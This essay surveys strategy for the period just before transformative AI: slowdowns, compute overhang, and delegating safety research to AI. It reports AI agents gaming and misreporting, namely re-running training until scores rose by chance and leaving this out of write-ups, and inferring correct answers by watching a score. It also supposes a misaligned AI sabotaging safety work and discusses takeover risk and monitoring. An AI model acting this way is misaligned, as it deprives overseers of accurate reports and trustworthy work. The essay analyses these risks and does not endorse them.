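The forecast without any slowdown is even less certain. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a related model in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a better test score means a more useful product. That one change delays the automation of white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is four times the largest delay in the table, so the table's figures are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

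By that comparison, Amodei's measures are much too weak to gain the extra year or two he wants, as Gould and Bostock point out. A regulator would have to make the wait much longer or add something like a cap on research computing. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, but if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days, Anthropic has probably given up much less than six weeks of its lead. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a real pause, since the company might be using its chips for a later stage of training. The delay could still be worthwhile if the security and alignment work succeeds, though the model doesn't measure whether it will.

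### The case for slowing now

Many people who want to slow down now doubt that anyone will manage it later. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that turning a first proposal into an enforceable rule takes four to six years in the US. Congress has to pass a law, an agency needs money and staff, and the agency then spends a year or two consulting on the details. A process that began today would finish between 2030 and 2032. That would be years too late if AI research is fully automated in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, but in time if it happens in 2040, Erdil's median forecast.

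According to the August proposals, the US government could require companies to slow down immediately, with little setup. That seems plausible for a crude emergency pause, but audited caps on computing power would probably need the preparation the reader describes.

Commercial pressure is another reason not to wait. As models become more valuable, companies and governments have more to lose by stopping, and Stein-Perlman saw this growing momentum as a reason against a late slowdown. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could increase dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Governments would also have a strong means of slowing development, because frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. Nobody knows whether the will to slow down or the incentive to continue will grow faster.

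A company also gives up nothing today by promising to slow down later. When the time comes, managers can say that the danger is still a few months off, and nobody has agreed on the signs that would prove them wrong. Greenblatt and Larsen guess that companies will go past the point where they ought to pause without ever deciding to continue. Conditions set in advance and judged by outsiders would make this harder, but a company would have to accept them before it knew what it would have to give up.

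Even a company that kept its promise might not have enough time. Lifland thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the US lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate a slowdown. The agreement could be Plan A or "Plan S", a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

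Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their own cap on computing power is probably not enough to prevent a takeover, so they treat both agreements as more durable replacements for the cap. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months.

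Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He does want to slow down, and wants the US to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of the essay, agrees that the US has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

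One commenter on the pretraining delay used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when a competitor does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But the calculation leaves out any effect on other people's decisions. Suppose stopping might persuade everyone to slow down, and a joint slowdown would have a 95% chance of going well. Stopping would then be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of persuading them. That is a lot to expect from one company, though a pause by the US government might be more likely to persuade others.

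In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) disputes the idea that the US has only a few months to use. The US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, chips increasingly take the place of researchers, so the side with more chips can run more experiments and move faster. If Parrack is right, the US could use up its lead of a few months and still win it back. The argument is weaker if export controls fail or if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. It also doesn't address competition between US companies.

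### When a slowdown would end in a jump

Slowing early could make crunch time shorter if progress speeds up sharply afterwards. This could happen if the slowdown creates a compute overhang, an unused ability to scale up computing power quickly. Suppose the largest training run would normally grow tenfold each year, but a law allows it only to double. After two years, it is 4 times as large as at the start instead of 100 times, which leaves a 25-fold gap. If a company then closed the gap with a single training run, that run would add about 17 months of normal growth at once.

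According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, for that to happen, the limit has to end suddenly (or someone has to evade it), and progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been. A limit might end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign competitor. If officials instead relaxed the limit gradually, letting training runs grow 20-fold a year, closing the gap would take more than four and a half years.

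Companies would also need enough chips ready. Larsen and Dean's cap is vulnerable here because it only changes how companies use the chips they have. If a government suddenly lifted a 15% cap, a company returning to 64% could more than quadruple its research computing almost overnight. A tax that discouraged companies from buying chips would leave them with far fewer chips to switch to research.

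AI Impacts expects progress to catch up only partly after a slowdown, because a very large training run goes better if the company has already done a fairly large one. A company with weaker models will also have earned less money and had less help from AI in the meantime.

Some people would accept human-level AI arriving earlier if progress through crunch time were slower. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that this makes sense only if the safety gained from gradual progress outweighs the safety lost by having less time overall.

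A company's ability to catch up after a pause also determines how much of its lead it loses. If it can quickly return to where it would have been, it loses little, but its models may jump ahead when it resumes. If it can only continue from where it stopped, there is no jump, and its lead shrinks by a month for every month it pauses. The more of its lead a company loses, then, the smaller the jump should be, although critics sometimes say that a pause would both give away the lead and cause a dangerous jump.

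## Using near-transformative AI for safety research

A slowdown gains time for safety work, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI itself should do much of that work. Under this plan, when AI begins to automate AI research, a company would move a large part of its AI labour from building stronger models to protecting people from them. That work would make it safe to build a somewhat stronger generation of models, which would then do the safety work for the next generation.

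The rest of Cotra's plan depends on alignment, because people can't rely on the work of AI systems that are dishonest. AI could also find and fix security flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers exploit them. In biodefence, it could help detect new pathogens and develop treatments faster. She also hopes AI can improve collective decisions, for example by finding compromises that rival governments would accept.

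Cotra defends using AI to make AI safe, which may sound circular, by comparing AI to cars, which helped criminals but also the police. She admits that AI is a harder case, because society had decades to adjust to cars and may have only a year or two to adjust to AI. She says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this approach in their public safety plans.

### When AI is useful but not yet too dangerous

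The plan needs a period when AI greatly speeds up safety research but people can still control it. Somebody has to notice that period approaching, and it has to last at least six months to a year even without a drastic slowdown. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything to safety research.

Using AI for safety research also depends on the order in which AI gains its skills. An AI might be very good at making later models learn faster but bad at everything else, including safety research. A company could then enter crunch time with no AI able to help with safety until its research suddenly produced a superintelligence.

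*AI for AI safety*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses the term "sweet spot" for the range of capabilities in which AI could radically improve safety but could not disempower humanity, given people's defences. The upper end of this range therefore depends on the defences as well as the models.

As a made-up example, suppose AI becomes useful for safety at 60 on some scale of capability, could overpower people at 75, and gains 2.5 points a month. The useful period lasts six months. Defences that raise the upper limit to 80 extend it to eight months, and halving the rate of progress as well extends it to 16. (Real capabilities don't lie on a single scale, so the range could differ from task to task. AI might be able to help negotiators before it can help alignment researchers.)

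Carlsmith thinks that if people can restrain AI development for only a limited time, this range is a natural place to do it, because AI is less helpful before it and could take over after it. But he doesn't consider the argument decisive, partly because early restraint could make later restraint easier, as Stein-Perlman also argued.

Some critics doubt that the range exists, because an AI clever enough to solve alignment may also be clever enough to defeat the defences. One reply is that weaker AI could do a useful part of the safety work under supervision, and people could use the results to decide whether to trust a stronger model with more. In a 2024 critique that Carlsmith quotes, Leahy and colleagues call the whole approach "an ordering error", arguing that people must align AI before they can safely use it to align anything. A reader of the essay pointed out that one careful company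 is not enough, because survival depends on how far every other developer has gone.

### How the plan could fail

If the plan fails, Cotra thinks the most likely reason is that companies never really tried it. If a company had AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people, she guesses that perhaps 100 of them, or 0.1%, would work on safety. A 20% share would put 20,000 on safety and still leave 80,000 for everything else. If the work divided perfectly, a job that took 20,000 workers one week would take 100 workers nearly four years, which is far longer than crunch time might last.

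Her main reason is competition. A company under pressure from its rivals will want to use its best researchers, human or AI, to stay ahead. Wiblin noted when introducing the interview that no company had said what fraction of its AI labour it would redirect. Large organisations are also bad at sudden changes, and managers could spend much of a short window debating whether it had begun. Cotra would prefer companies to raise the safety share steadily as their models improve, so that they don't need a huge jump at the end.

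A law could require a minimum share, like the 25% of computing power that Lifland and colleagues suggest, but Cotra doubts that regulators have the technical knowledge to enforce one. Companies might agree on a share among themselves, though she expects that to raise antitrust problems.

Cotra treats a pause as a matter of degree. By default, almost 100% of AI labour would go into making AI more capable, and in a full pause none would. A company could choose any share in between and use the rest for protective work. She would accept some further progress during a slowdown if it made AI much better at, say, biodefence without making it uncontrollable.

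Even a company that redirected its AIs to safety work might get bad work from them. A misaligned AI could do excellent capabilities research but deliberately do poor safety research, because good safety research would hinder its goals. It would also have reason to do biodefence badly if it wanted to threaten people with a pathogen later. People can monitor and check the work of an AI they don't trust, but thorough checking takes time and may miss things. Cotra hopes that if a company discovered sabotage, the news would persuade governments to slow AI down. People would then have to do the safety work without AI's help.

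Uneven skills are a less sinister problem. Training works best where success is quick to recognise. A developer can see in seconds whether code runs, but it takes a year to find out whether an AI can manage a year-long project. AI might therefore design an excellent protective mask but be bad at running the factory that makes it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capability index.

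Cotra expects AI to be weakest at things like moral philosophy and policy design. Much safety research resembles ordinary machine learning, so AI should be more useful there. An AI that is good at AI research can, by definition, help improve AI, so a company could also use it to fill gaps in the AI's own skills.

Another problem for charities, universities and governments is that they don't own the best models. The leading company might keep its strongest model to itself, or charge a price that reflects what it could earn by using the same chips to build its next model. Cotra expects AI labour to be for sale at the start of crunch time, because competition between the leading companies is close. She is much less sure that it will still be for sale later, since rapid self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one.

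A mild version of this has already happened. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), and they report that Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

### How well AI does research now

AI already speeds up some human research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a 1.8-fold speedup from a newer model, measured on a single task whose result was easy to measure.

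AI does much worse when it has to find a new idea by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked two models to invent a method for improving a trained model. Researchers had recently published a good one, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, but neither AI had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35% on a more generous measure that ignores how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 may have lowered its score, if they applied in this test.

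Both models also overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the numbers. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. Newer models still failed to match the human method, even though their training data probably included it.

Kirgis and colleagues set a more open task. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

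The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them their drafts were not good enough, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

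The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the scores were low enough that a somewhat kinder grader would probably have rejected both papers too.

The results are very different when a computer can score the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a problem in which a weak model has to supervise a stronger one, much as people may have to supervise superintelligent AI. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. In five more days, the agents reached 0.97, for about $18,000.

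The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another of their methods failed on coding. One of the top methods produced no clear improvement when the team tried it on a production model at Anthropic. The agents also cheated in ways the team had not predicted. For instance, they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were correct.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents' leading methods improved on the untrained models in all ten cases, even on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven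 of the ten problems, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven.

The comparison favored the AI because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests and AI searching for methods that do well on them. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers received $150. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts.

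Chen and colleagues also ran a small version of Cotra's plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, and the two models were very close in ability. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could align a far more capable successor.

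### How much of alignment anyone can check

AI's successes in mathematics show how much reliable checking helps. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step and rejects bad proofs, so an AI can produce many bad proofs without misleading anyone.

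In some alignment work, researchers can measure how often a model lies in a set of test situations, and agents can try hundreds of ways to reduce that rate. But a model could pass those tests and still behave badly in a situation they didn't cover. No program can yet verify that a model will remain trustworthy once it is able to take over.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment lack clear criteria for success, and that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Its examples include deciding whether a system is safe overall and choosing which lines of research deserve more resources. Human researchers also make mistakes on such tasks, but developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people are least likely to catch. AI may also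 make kinds of errors that human reviewers haven't learned to look for.

In most fields, people can correct a hidden error once something goes wrong, but by then it may be too late to correct a mistaken decision to trust a superintelligent AI.

Capabilities research may also benefit more from automation than safety research does. Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. If companies can build much stronger models mainly by improving measurable scores, then AI's poor judgement will hold back safety research more than capabilities research, which is close to the unlucky order of skills Cotra describes.

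One response is to turn more of alignment into work that a computer can check. Cotra suggests that if AI becomes very good at mathematics, funders should shift towards more mathematical kinds of safety research. The proofs of 2026 make this more attractive, though the usefulness of a proof about an AI system depends on how accurate its assumptions about the system are. Wen and colleagues expect people's main task to become designing tests that agents can't easily game.

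More AI workers would not remove the need for serial time either. Cotra notes that a hundred AI systems could search for each insight behind a deep theory in parallel, but they would still have to find the insights in order.

On the present evidence, alignment work can be checked well enough for AI to make useful progress on known, measurable failures. The experiments don't show that AI can discover unfamiliar failures or judge whether a much stronger model is safe, so people still need to make the plan's most important decisions.

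### What has to be ready beforehand

Tyre's 2021 list of preparations assumed that people would do most of the final work. Safety researchers would need access to the most advanced models and to be close enough to the developers for their results to affect what gets released. They should already have learned the relevant fields and good research methods, because studying during the last few months would waste scarce time.

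Tyre also suggested that researchers practise for crunch time. Once a year, they could spend a week or a month trying to be as productive as possible regardless of cost, perhaps by paying someone to be constantly available to talk problems through. They should find out how much rest gives them the best results, since people who believe everything is at stake will be tempted to work until they are too exhausted to be useful. They should also practise learning new tools quickly, because important ones might appear every month.

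Readers proposed emergency drills in which a group pretends a company has just announced a breakthrough. One reader wanted people to decide in advance who would declare crunch time and on what grounds, so that they wouldn't spend much of it arguing about whether it had started.

Cotra wants people to focus now on what AI will be least able to speed up later. An AI might design a better vaccine in a week, but it can't instantly build a factory or fill a warehouse, so she wants governments and charities to stockpile vaccines and protective equipment now. Ideas also take years to spread, so officials are more likely to consider a treaty between the US and China during crunch time if they started hearing about it long before. Governments should remove the rules that make it hard for them to use AI, or regulators will be far slower than the companies they regulate.

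Funders need to prepare to buy AI labour. When Cotra gave the interview, she worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where more than 80% of grant money paid for salaries. She said that in a few years most of it might need to be spent on computing power. Grants there usually began with a junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval, which would be a poor way to decide quickly whether to spend a billion dollars. She suggests regularly testing which parts of grantees' work AI can do, and tracking AI spending separately to see whether it is growing fast enough.

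Computing power may also become much more expensive just when funders need it. Cotra suggests holding investments that rise with its price, such as shares in chip makers. If a foundation had $1 billion in cash and the price of computing tripled, it could buy only a third as much as before. If half its money had been in shares that also tripled, it would have $2 billion and could buy two-thirds as much. The foundation could also own chips and rent them out until crunch time, then take them back, but it would still need a company's permission to run the best models on them.
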